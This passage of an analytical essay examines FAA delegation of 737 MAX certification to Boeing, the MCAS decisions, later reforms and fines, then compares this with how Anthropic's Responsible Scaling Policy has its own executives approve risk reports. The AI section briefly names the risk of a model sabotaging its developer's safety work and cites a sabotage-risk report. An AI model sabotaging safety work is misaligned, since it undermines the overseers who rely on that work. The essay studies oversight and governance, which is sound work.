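4. A unit member checks this evidence against the rule. If the FAA has delegated the finding, she can approve it herself. If the FAA has kept it, she usually recommends approval and an FAA engineer decides.
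5. The FAA reviews some of the unit's work and certifies the aircraft if it meets the minimum standards.

The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and to review anything new or critical to safety itself. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the tasks the FAA first kept and later delegated included safety documents for the software involved in both crashes.

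Delegation on this scale was normal. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. But the FAA also let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans at first, and more later. The review's members did not think this was common practice. Boeing employees therefore helped decide both how Boeing would show compliance and whether it had done so.

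The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff for about 1,500 unit members. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, one for every 60 or more unit members, and they also had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, some of whom were new and had little certification experience.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing its employees protested against a plan to further reduce FAA engineers' involvement. They wrote that expecting a profit-making company to always make the right findings "contradicts human nature". The unions had an interest in protecting FAA jobs, but the review's members also doubted that the office had enough experienced people.

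The ODA also made it harder for unit members to talk to the FAA. Members with concerns had to try to resolve them inside Boeing's unit first. Boeing's guidelines let them contact the FAA directly only to understand one of its methods of showing compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The change had a sensible purpose, since FAA specialists had been receiving more questions than they could easily handle, but it also gave Boeing control over most of what unit members told the FAA.

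### The case for delegation

An engineer who has worked on Boeing's flight controls for years probably understands them better than anyone the FAA could hire. Most aviation authorities delegate for this reason. The review's members concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator is engaged and supervises it adequately.

Ending delegation would also be expensive. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. That is about $2.20 for each of the 811 million passengers who boarded domestic flights on US airlines that year. The net cost would be lower, because manufacturers would no longer pay their own staff to do the same work. Recruiting enough staff would be a harder problem than the cost, because many people with the right skills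 already work for the manufacturers.

Elwell's estimate is a good argument against ending delegation, but it does little to justify keeping supervision as it was. It works out to $180,000 per employee, so doubling the office that oversaw Boeing would have cost about $8 million a year.

The safety record that defenders of the system also cite is better evidence for delegation in general than for letting companies appoint and manage the designees. By the FAA's figures, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in the two decades before the Lion Air crash, and only one passenger died on an American airline between 2010 and 2018. But most of the aircraft flying in those years had entered service before the ODA existed. Boeing's 787, one of the first airliners certified under it, was grounded for three and a half months in 2013 after two of its batteries caught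 fire or smoked.

### What MCAS did

In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to a new fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and did not think it had time to design a new aircraft. It decided instead to fit larger engines to the 737, first certified in 1967. The 737 sits close to the ground, so the new engines would fit only if Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

When the MAX's angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high, its engines tended to push the nose up further. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a steep turn that every new airliner must perform for certification, pilots also felt the control column become lighter, although the rules required its resistance to increase smoothly.

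Boeing tried fitting small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors measuring the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

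At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots corrected the movement but the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS could activate again.

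Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. FAA guidance for test pilots allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing applied these figures to airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move it just over 1 degree, which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

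The higher limit made this assumption much more important. MCAS would have stopped by itself after about two seconds under the original limit, before the pilot had to do anything, but it could run for about nine seconds under the new one. A pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full 2.5 degrees, and possibly a second activation soon after.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part dates back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem. The Lion Air pilots also faced several alarms at once, and countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing should not have counted on pilots responding correctly, although it was possible. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight,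 the crew regained control after an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to cut the power to the stabiliser.

The assumption also affected how Boeing rated the danger of a malfunction. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". FAA guidance does not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so the higher rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor. A hazardous failure must happen less than once in ten million flight hours. Boeing met this target by multiplying the chance that MCAS would fail by the one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in certain unusual flight conditions at the time. By this method, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would be acceptable. The review's members called this a non-standard way to show compliance. The method makes sense only if failures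 outside those conditions are much less dangerous, but both crashes began soon after take-off.

### Who approved what, and what the FAA did not know

The House committee's staff reconstructed most of the decisions about MCAS from Boeing's emails and internal records.

| Date | What happened | Who approved or knew | What the FAA missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Four unit members later knew | The result |
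| June 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system | A unit member agreed | The reason for the wording |
| December 2015 | A unit member asked whether one failed sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor | The question |
| March 30, 2016 | Boeing expanded MCAS | The MAX's general manager and chief project engineer | Only one of three FAA offices knew |
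| The same day | Boeing asked to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The FAA office that handled pilot training agreed | That Boeing had just expanded MCAS |
| June 2016 | A unit member questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activation | Boeing made minor adjustments | The concern |

The 2012 simulator result contradicted the four-second assumption before the FAA had delegated any tasks. The pilot called the condition "catastrophic", and Boeing recorded in its hazard assessment that after such a slow response he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Although one pilot in one session is poor evidence of how long pilots take on average, the result should have led Boeing to run more tests, because test pilots are more skilled than most airline pilots and usually know what is coming. The committee found no evidence that any of the four unit members told the FAA about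 the result, and no rule required them to.

The 2013 plan is the clearest evidence of motive. MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser on older 737s. Staff on the MAX programme warned that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and an entry in Boeing's tracking database read, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The staff decided to keep using the name MCAS within the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They then asked a unit member whether this was acceptable, and he said it was.

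Boeing disputes the committee's interpretation. In a September 2020 letter, its lawyer wrote that "Boeing did not hide MCAS", and that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system to the FAA by name and described it as new. He said the 2013 meeting had ended with a decision to keep the name. The committee replied that he had left out the rest of the decision, which was about what to tell people outside Boeing. But it accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described the system as new.

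This makes the 2013 plan less important than it first appears, since the FAA could have learned without it that MCAS was new. But the inspector general found that the FAA's engineers did not examine MCAS in detail because Boeing had described it in early briefings as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions.

In 2016, FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS because they took part in the flight tests, but they did not tell the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit or the one that handled pilot training. Boeing did not tell those offices either, and left some of the certification plans out of date. Hours after expanding MCAS, Boeing asked the training office to let it remove MCAS from the manual. It later told Congress that pilots did not need the extra detail. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the expansion with the request.

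Some Boeing managers did not understand the system either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the expansion of MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. His approval therefore looks more like ignorance than concealment.

Another unit member learned in 2017 that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft. His silence is harder to excuse because the alert was part of the design that the FAA had certified, so Boeing was breaking an explicit requirement.

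### What the 2016 survey measured

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing compiled the results of a survey of its unit members about "undue pressure". A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Journalists and politicians usually quote the findings that 39% of respondents said they had faced undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

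The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the 39% in three ways in the same report. It says that these employees "perceived" undue pressure, that they "experienced" it, and that they perceived "potential" undue pressure. The last wording is the safest to rely on because it claims the least. A unit member who thinks her manager might pressure her could truthfully say that she perceives potential pressure, even if it has never happened.

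Neither percentage can safely be applied to all 1,500 unit members, because those with a grievance may have been more eager than others to answer the survey, or more afraid to. The survey also covered Boeing's unit members generally, not only those who worked on MCAS, and those who felt pressure did not necessarily give in to it.

The survey is a bad sign even on the weakest reading. The FAA requires companies to let unit members work without undue pressure, and nearly three in ten respondents feared consequences if they reported a breach. If those fears were common, the FAA would have received fewer complaints than the problem warranted. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the MAX's general manager, told the committee's staff that they had known about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant issue.

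Other evidence supports the survey but does not show how widespread the pressure was. The FAA's oversight office interviewed unit members and required Boeing to take corrective action. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance case, unrelated to the Lion Air crash, about pressure on unit members. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA rejected the reply. In 2019 and 2020 the agency opened two more investigations into possible pressure.

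Some FAA employees also feared speaking up. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 34% of respondents said fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report safety issues. This figure is not directly comparable with Boeing's 29%, because the questions were different and only a quarter of the FAA staff replied. But it suggests that having approvers work for the regulator instead of the company would not by itself make them feel free to object.

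### FAA managers who overruled their engineers

The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who had objected to a Boeing design. None of these cases involved MCAS, but they are relevant here because Boeing paid neither the engineers nor the managers.

One dispute concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through the controls behind it, as happened in 1989 to a United Airlines DC-10 that crashed in Iowa, killing 112 people. In 1997 the FAA had told Boeing that fitting new engines to the 737 would require reassessing how well its controls could survive such damage. The MAX had new engines but kept the old cable layout. When the FAA proposed a way for Boeing to show that this layout was safe enough, at least six of the agency's specialists refused to endorse it.

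An expert panel agreed with the specialists in January 2017, and so did a review board. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and the agency certified the MAX with the cable unchanged. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, who had recommended against this. It accepted that managers may overrule their staff but thought the managers had not answered the objections persuasively.

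The other main case concerned copper foil that protects the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing stopped fitting the foil to part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings this way before the FAA had approved the change. The oversight office rejected the change on February 22, 2019, because the engineers thought it raised the risk of a fuel tank igniting. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. One FAA official told the committee's staff that building the wings first let Boeing argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars.

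Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with this. He said manufacturers could build what they liked at their own financial risk, since they could not deliver anything without FAA approval. That is legally correct, but a regulator may find it much harder to reject 40 finished pairs of wings than a drawing.

Suspicion of the FAA's managers was bipartisan. In 2020, staff working for Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests to decide whether the MAX could fly again. The staff also said the agency's leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

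These FAA managers fit the definition of capture better than most members of Boeing's unit, although nobody has shown that they acted in bad faith. In the FAA's staff survey, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Making engineers government employees does not solve the problem if Boeing can appeal their decisions to a manager who wants to keep the industry happy.

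### How much shared incentives explain

Everyone working on the MAX had reasons to avoid delay. Leverkuhn's team kept a countdown clock in its conference room, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to schedule. One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of older 737s fly the MAX without simulator training. A unit member who insisted that MCAS was a major new function would have endangered that goal and annoyed the managers who controlled her career.

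Boeing sometimes put safety ahead of the schedule. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, it halted MAX flights because a supplier might have sent it defective engine parts. But the parts were easy to inspect, and the halt lasted less than a week. Redesigning MCAS or retraining thousands of pilots would have cost Boeing far more.

Shared incentives explain the 2013 plan well, because the people who wrote it gave cost and extra certification work as their reasons. They explain less fully why unit members didn't tell the FAA about their concerns. The members who questioned the single sensor and repeated activation were right about the dangers and raised them inside Boeing. Their colleagues reassured them, and on repeated activation concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Like Carl Bass at Andersen, these members gave good advice that their employer did not have to follow.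 But they also represented a regulator, which Bass did not, and the FAA could have forced a change if it had heard their concerns.

Every known mistake on the MAX favoured Boeing, but crash investigators have no reason to look for safe designs that unit members wrongly blocked. The pattern therefore proves little about whether unit members were biased, as was true of the similar pattern at Enron.

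The four-second assumption is the hardest part to blame on incentives. It came from the FAA's guidance, so an engineer on the agency's payroll would probably have accepted it too. The FAA's response to the Lion Air crash supports this. Nine days after the crash, it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, without mentioning MCAS, and let the MAX keep flying. FAA officials knew by then that one crew had failed to respond in time, but they still relied on other crews to do so. Boeing and the FAA made the same mistake because both relied on the same guidance, a common-cause failure that does not depend on who pays the approver.

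The Joint Authorities Technical Review nevertheless believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Its members thought that FAA staff who fully understood the system would have asked for a special analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. This is plausible, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that the rules were not written to cover. But the review also found that Boeing did not explain the sensor inputs or the limits on MCAS in the documents it submitted, and that the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Keeping the compliance decision at the FAA would therefore have helped only if an FAA engineer had also pressed Boeing for the details.

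The inspector general likewise focused more on the process than on anyone's motives. He concluded, according to the aviation news site AVweb, that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that gaps in the agency's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. His report also criticised the FAA's management and oversight. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) adds that the inspector general thought the agency had not yet done enough to fix its certification process. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations and said it had already made "substantial progress" on some, according to Aviacionaldia's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021).

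The House committee went further and blamed "regulatory capture", a judgement by one party's staff that not all the inquiries shared. The evidence for capture is good in the rudder and lightning cases, where FAA managers heard their engineers' objections and sided with Boeing. It is weaker for MCAS, because an agency can approve a system it does not understand without being captured. Under the ODA, a few dozen FAA staff supervised 1,500 people who had little direct contact with them, which made this ignorance more likely.

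Boeing is still responsible for the design, even if other factors contributed to the crashes. Investigators found problems with Lion Air's maintenance, which may explain why the sensor was wrong, but Boeing's design allowed one wrong sensor to force the nose down. Critics also questioned the pilots' skill, but both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

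Paying the unit members through the FAA instead of Boeing would not necessarily have changed the outcome, because they often broke no FAA rule by staying silent. An FAA employee in the same job might also have let her colleagues talk her out of a concern. But she would not have needed Boeing's permission to mention it to the agency's specialists, and Boeing could not have held up her promotion for doing so. Congress tried to give unit members some of that freedom in a law it passed in December 2020.

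## Protecting employees who approve on a regulator's behalf

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, 21 months after the second MAX crash. Congress left the unit members on Boeing's payroll and tried to make it safer for them to refuse approval, rather than moving the findings on Boeing's aircraft back to FAA engineers.

According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the 2020 act also repealed two provisions of a law enacted on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first crash, Lion Air's. One required the FAA to "delegate fully" every function in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation later showed a need for limits. The other set up an FAA office whose duties included making sure that companies used all the authority they had. The FAA can now keep work for itself without first finding fault with a company.

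### What the act changed

Since January 2022, anyone joining a unit that approves aircraft designs has needed the FAA's consent. This addresses the risk that a company will choose approvers it expects to be lenient. Under the U.S. Code, the agency has 30 days to judge each candidate's technical knowledge and character, and it may not hand that decision back to the company. It can also withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, without court review. That restores some of the pressure that older designees felt to decide as the FAA would. But the FAA can judge a candidate's knowledge from an application more easily than it can tell whom she fears, so the check probably works better against incompetence than against bias.

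The act addresses intimidation by banning interference with a unit member's work for the FAA. A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who interferes faces a civil penalty for each violation. The U.S. Code defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would see as an attempt at improper influence. Giving a unit member other duties that conflict with her approvals also counts as interference, which covers part of the self-review threat. A manager who gives her a smaller pay rise without saying why has probably not broken the law. A unit member who experiences interference must report it to an office at her own company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA.

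A unit member can also go to the FAA directly. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other, and the FAA must assign advisers to monitor the work of the members who make findings and keep in regular contact with them. Under these rules, the unit members who questioned MCAS's single sensor and repeated activation could have raised both points with an adviser, though the rules would not have required them to.

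Another provision makes the FAA less dependent on unit members. The FAA may not delegate findings about a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave. Boeing rated one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, so the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds, even though that assumption came from the FAA's own guidance. The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command.

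None of these measures changes who pays the approver. The act requires a new unit member to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company, or to work for one of its suppliers. Boeing still decides its unit members' pay and promotions, and whether they keep their jobs in a downturn. Congress authorised $3 million a year for the FAA to vet unit members. That is less than $3,000 for each member of Boeing's unit, and the money also has to cover every other company's unit.

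### What the expert panel found in 2024

The act required the FAA to convene a panel of experts within 30 days to review Boeing's safety culture and its delegated authority. The panel first met in March 2023, about two years late, and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Its 24 members included two from unions that represent Boeing workers, who had reasons to criticise Boeing, and four from other companies with delegated authority, who had reasons to protect delegation. Each recommendation needed the support of 18 members, so the 53 recommendations are unlikely to reflect only one side's interests.

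The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, conducted over 250 interviews and found some improvement. In 2021 Boeing had separated the management of its unit from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it had appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation.

It also found that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs first. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Few of these acts would meet the legal definition of interference, because a reassignment is neither blatant nor egregious and a manager can always give another reason for it.

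Despite the reorganisation, some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The company supervisor who decided an engineer's pay and career path was also one of the assessors in Boeing's annual audit of her work for the FAA. Managers who controlled pay and discipline might also investigate safety complaints from their own part of the company. Employees doubted that Boeing's reporting system was anonymous. The panel asked for figures showing whether the reforms for unit members had worked, but Boeing did not provide any.

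The managers' incentives had not changed much either. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the company's annual incentive award for 2022.

This is good evidence that retaliation remained possible, but it does not show how common retaliation was. The panel gave examples without counting them, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The seven surveys it analysed came from Boeing and two unions. When the FAA itself questioned a small sample of Boeing's unit members in 2021, about a third reported pressure or obstacles to being open with the agency. That is close to the 39% in Boeing's 2016 survey, but the questions and samples differed too much to show whether anything had changed.

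FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. The FAA could therefore still overrule a unit member who had resisted pressure from Boeing on its behalf. In September 2024 the agency accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

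### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug soon after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills an unused emergency exit. None of the 171 passengers and six crew suffered serious injuries, according to Michigan Public (2025). Boeing's workers had opened the plug at the factory to repair nearby rivets, then closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had recorded the job.

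An airliner needs a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets the safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. The MCAS fault was in a design that the FAA had certified. The door plug would have stayed on if Boeing had built the aircraft as designed, so the accident provides almost no evidence about whether unit members judge designs honestly.

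The Alaska Airlines door plug blowout is more relevant to airworthiness certificates, and it is awkward for people who want to end delegation. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency itself approved the aircraft in late 2023. The aircraft passed even though Boeing did not pay the approver. By then the cabin wall hid the plug, and no paperwork suggested that anyone had opened it. An approver at the end of a production line depends heavily on other people's records.

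The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in June 2025 that lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight had combined with ineffective FAA inspections and audits. Majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) had earlier reported in a memo that workers making some parts in the Seattle area and Salt Lake City inspected the quality of their own work. The FAA acknowledged that this looked like an inherent conflict of interest.

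In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's response to the accident, calling its efforts to fix production problems and deal with undue pressure "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The agency was not using data to decide what to audit and had not ensured that Boeing and its suppliers could produce parts that matched the approved designs. Changes to the FAA's review process had also delayed its decisions on complaints of undue pressure. The DOT OIG (2024) found that FAA managers began trying to expand the functions of Boeing's unit without knowing that the agency was still investigating such complaints. The ban on interference can't do much if the people who decide how much to delegate don't know about alleged violations.

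### Fines and the criminal case

On September 12, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned quality control at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, and at its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The agency also found that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

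Both supporters and critics of delegation can cite this case. The unit member reached the right finding despite working for Boeing, and the FAA learned about the pressure. But nearly three years after the act, a colleague still pushed her to approve an aircraft she had found non-compliant. The FAA did not announce whether she gave in.

The $3.1 million penalty was too small to deter a company of Boeing's size. The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, yet the total for hundreds of violations equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The FAA also fined the company rather than individual supervisors, who would feel a penalty more and whom the act had made subject to penalties. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing did not disclose the payment.

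The FAA had proposed a $1,066,655 penalty in an earlier case, partly because managers had allegedly pressured unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. Pressure on unit members therefore continued after the act, but two cases are too few to show whether it became rarer.

The criminal case ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training office about MCAS. The department agreed to defer prosecution in return for $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken that agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then dropped the charge in exchange for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The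 judge dismissed the case in November 2025, though he disagreed that this served the public interest. Under the final agreement, Boeing hires a compliance consultant, whom it pays as it does its in-house certifiers, instead of having the outside monitor that the plea deal would have required.

### Boeing's authority in late 2026

Boeing's unit never lost its power to approve parts of designs. The FAA renewed the company's ODA in May 2025, and the renewal runs for three years from June 1 unless the agency intervenes.

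Boeing regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates in stages. The FAA had withdrawn it for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after quality problems in production. From September 29, 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates in alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). It then let Boeing issue all MAX and 787 certificates from July 20, 2026, because eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued them (FAA, 2026).

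The alternating weeks allowed an unusually fair comparison between approvers employed by Boeing and public ones, because aircraft finished in one of Boeing's weeks should be, on average, as good as those finished the week after. If unit members had been going easy on their employer, they should have found fewer faults than the public approvers did.

There are still reasons to be cautious about the result. The FAA gave no numbers when it announced the decision, so outsiders can't tell how close the findings were or whether the trial was large enough to reveal a difference. Boeing also knew that a good result would win back its authority, so until July it had an unusual reason to want strict unit members. And the trial tested only the final check of a finished aircraft against an approved design, which a second inspector can repeat, like the pollution readings in Gujarat. Nobody has run a similar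 trial on judgements about whether a new design is safe enough.

Boeing is building aircraft faster. After the door-plug accident the FAA limited it to 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. FAA head Bryan Bedford said his aim was "not to soften" the requirements on Boeing but to be "more collaborative" in decisions (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Higher targets could easily increase the pressure on unit members, since a delivery schedule was the motive in the case the FAA penalised.

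The agency has kept more of the difficult design work for itself. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7, a shorter version of the aircraft, on August 3 after almost a decade of review. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, pilot alerts and assumptions about human behaviour, the areas where it had known too little about MCAS.

In November 2026 the inspector general announced another audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. The audit will cover the FAA's recently revised method of assessing manufacturers' risks, as the German aviation site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

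### Whether the findings should return to the FAA

Boeing's unit has just over 1,000 members. The FAA's 2019 estimate implies a cost of $180,000 per employee, so replacing all of them with public employees would cost about $180 million a year. That is around $300,000 for each of the 600 airliners Boeing delivered in 2025, a small fraction of each one's price. The real cost would probably be lower, because many unit members also do other work for Boeing.

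Expertise is a better reason than expense to let Boeing's employees keep making the findings. The expert panel reported that experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA office that oversees it. If the FAA hired engineers from the unit, their knowledge would go out of date as Boeing's designs changed.

Making approvers public employees would remove the threat to their pay and promotion, which the act left in place. It would not have led anyone to find the missing bolts, and public employment did not protect the FAA engineers whose managers sided with Boeing over the rudder cable and the lightning foil. If FAA employees made the findings, the agency would therefore also need to limit managers' power to overrule their staff.

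The evidence favours delegating some findings but not others. Repeatable checks, such as whether an aircraft matches its drawings, seem reasonably safe to delegate if the FAA repeats a random sample. Judgements about new and dangerous features are harder to check afterwards, so the FAA should make them itself, as it partly did for the MAX 7.

The unit members who remain at Boeing would still need better protection. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA only to evaluate whether removing supervisors from the annual audit would help. They could go further by barring anyone responsible for deliveries from deciding unit members' pay, promotion and furloughs. Congress could also have the FAA pay unit members from a levy on manufacturers, much as public companies fund the board that inspects their auditors. That would require amending the 2020 act, which ties every new unit member to the company or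 its suppliers.

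## Who signs off on safety at AI developers

Safety staff at an AI developer have only the authority their employer gives them, whereas a Boeing unit member who refuses an approval is using the FAA's authority. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that regulation in California, New York and the European Union builds on developers' own safety frameworks. Each company still writes its framework and decides who must approve a model.

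### How Anthropic approves its own risk assessments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's safety work. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the ninth since September 2023. It requires Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the models the company has released and some that it uses only internally, and goes through these steps:

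1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board.

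The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a shorter analysis of that model's risks. The policy has no separate approval steps for these analyses, but the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release models.

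The officer's other duties create a self-review threat, because the same person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees its implementation and then judges whether the resulting safeguards are good enough. An accountant with comparable duties would help write the accounting rules, keep the books and audit those books.

The policy does not name the officer, but in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. If he still holds it, both approvers of a Risk Report are founders who have large stakes in the company and face much of the same pressure. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

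Other employees have some means to object. At least 200 of them must receive the complete report, and staff with ordinary clearance get a version with few redactions. Employees can report violations of the policy anonymously, and can choose to report them to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic also hires an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its judgements were right.

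Boeing's unit members had much less freedom to take a concern outside their own unit than Anthropic employees have under this policy. But no regulator receives the complaints that Anthropic employees make under it.

### When the board and the Trust must agree

The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if comparison with other developers is a major part of the case for going ahead. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis. For example, a new model might be able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, but withholding it might make the world little safer if a competitor's model already on the market can do the same.

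Requiring extra consent here makes sense, because any company can use its competitors as an excuse. But the policy does not say who decides whether the comparison played a major role, and the officer has the power to interpret the policy. Two executives who wanted to avoid a vote could argue that the model was safe in absolute terms.

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

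That could be true and still make the officer's job harder. When MAX unit members worried that MCAS could activate repeatedly, their colleagues concluded that this violated no real requirement. An officer who can point to a fixed limit is in a stronger position than one who has to argue that the benefits do not justify the risks.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely.

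Deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold takes a lot of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Moore and his colleagues found bias in subjective assessments by people loyal to one side, and those people badly underestimated it. To its credit, Anthropic did not rely on its determination alone and also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

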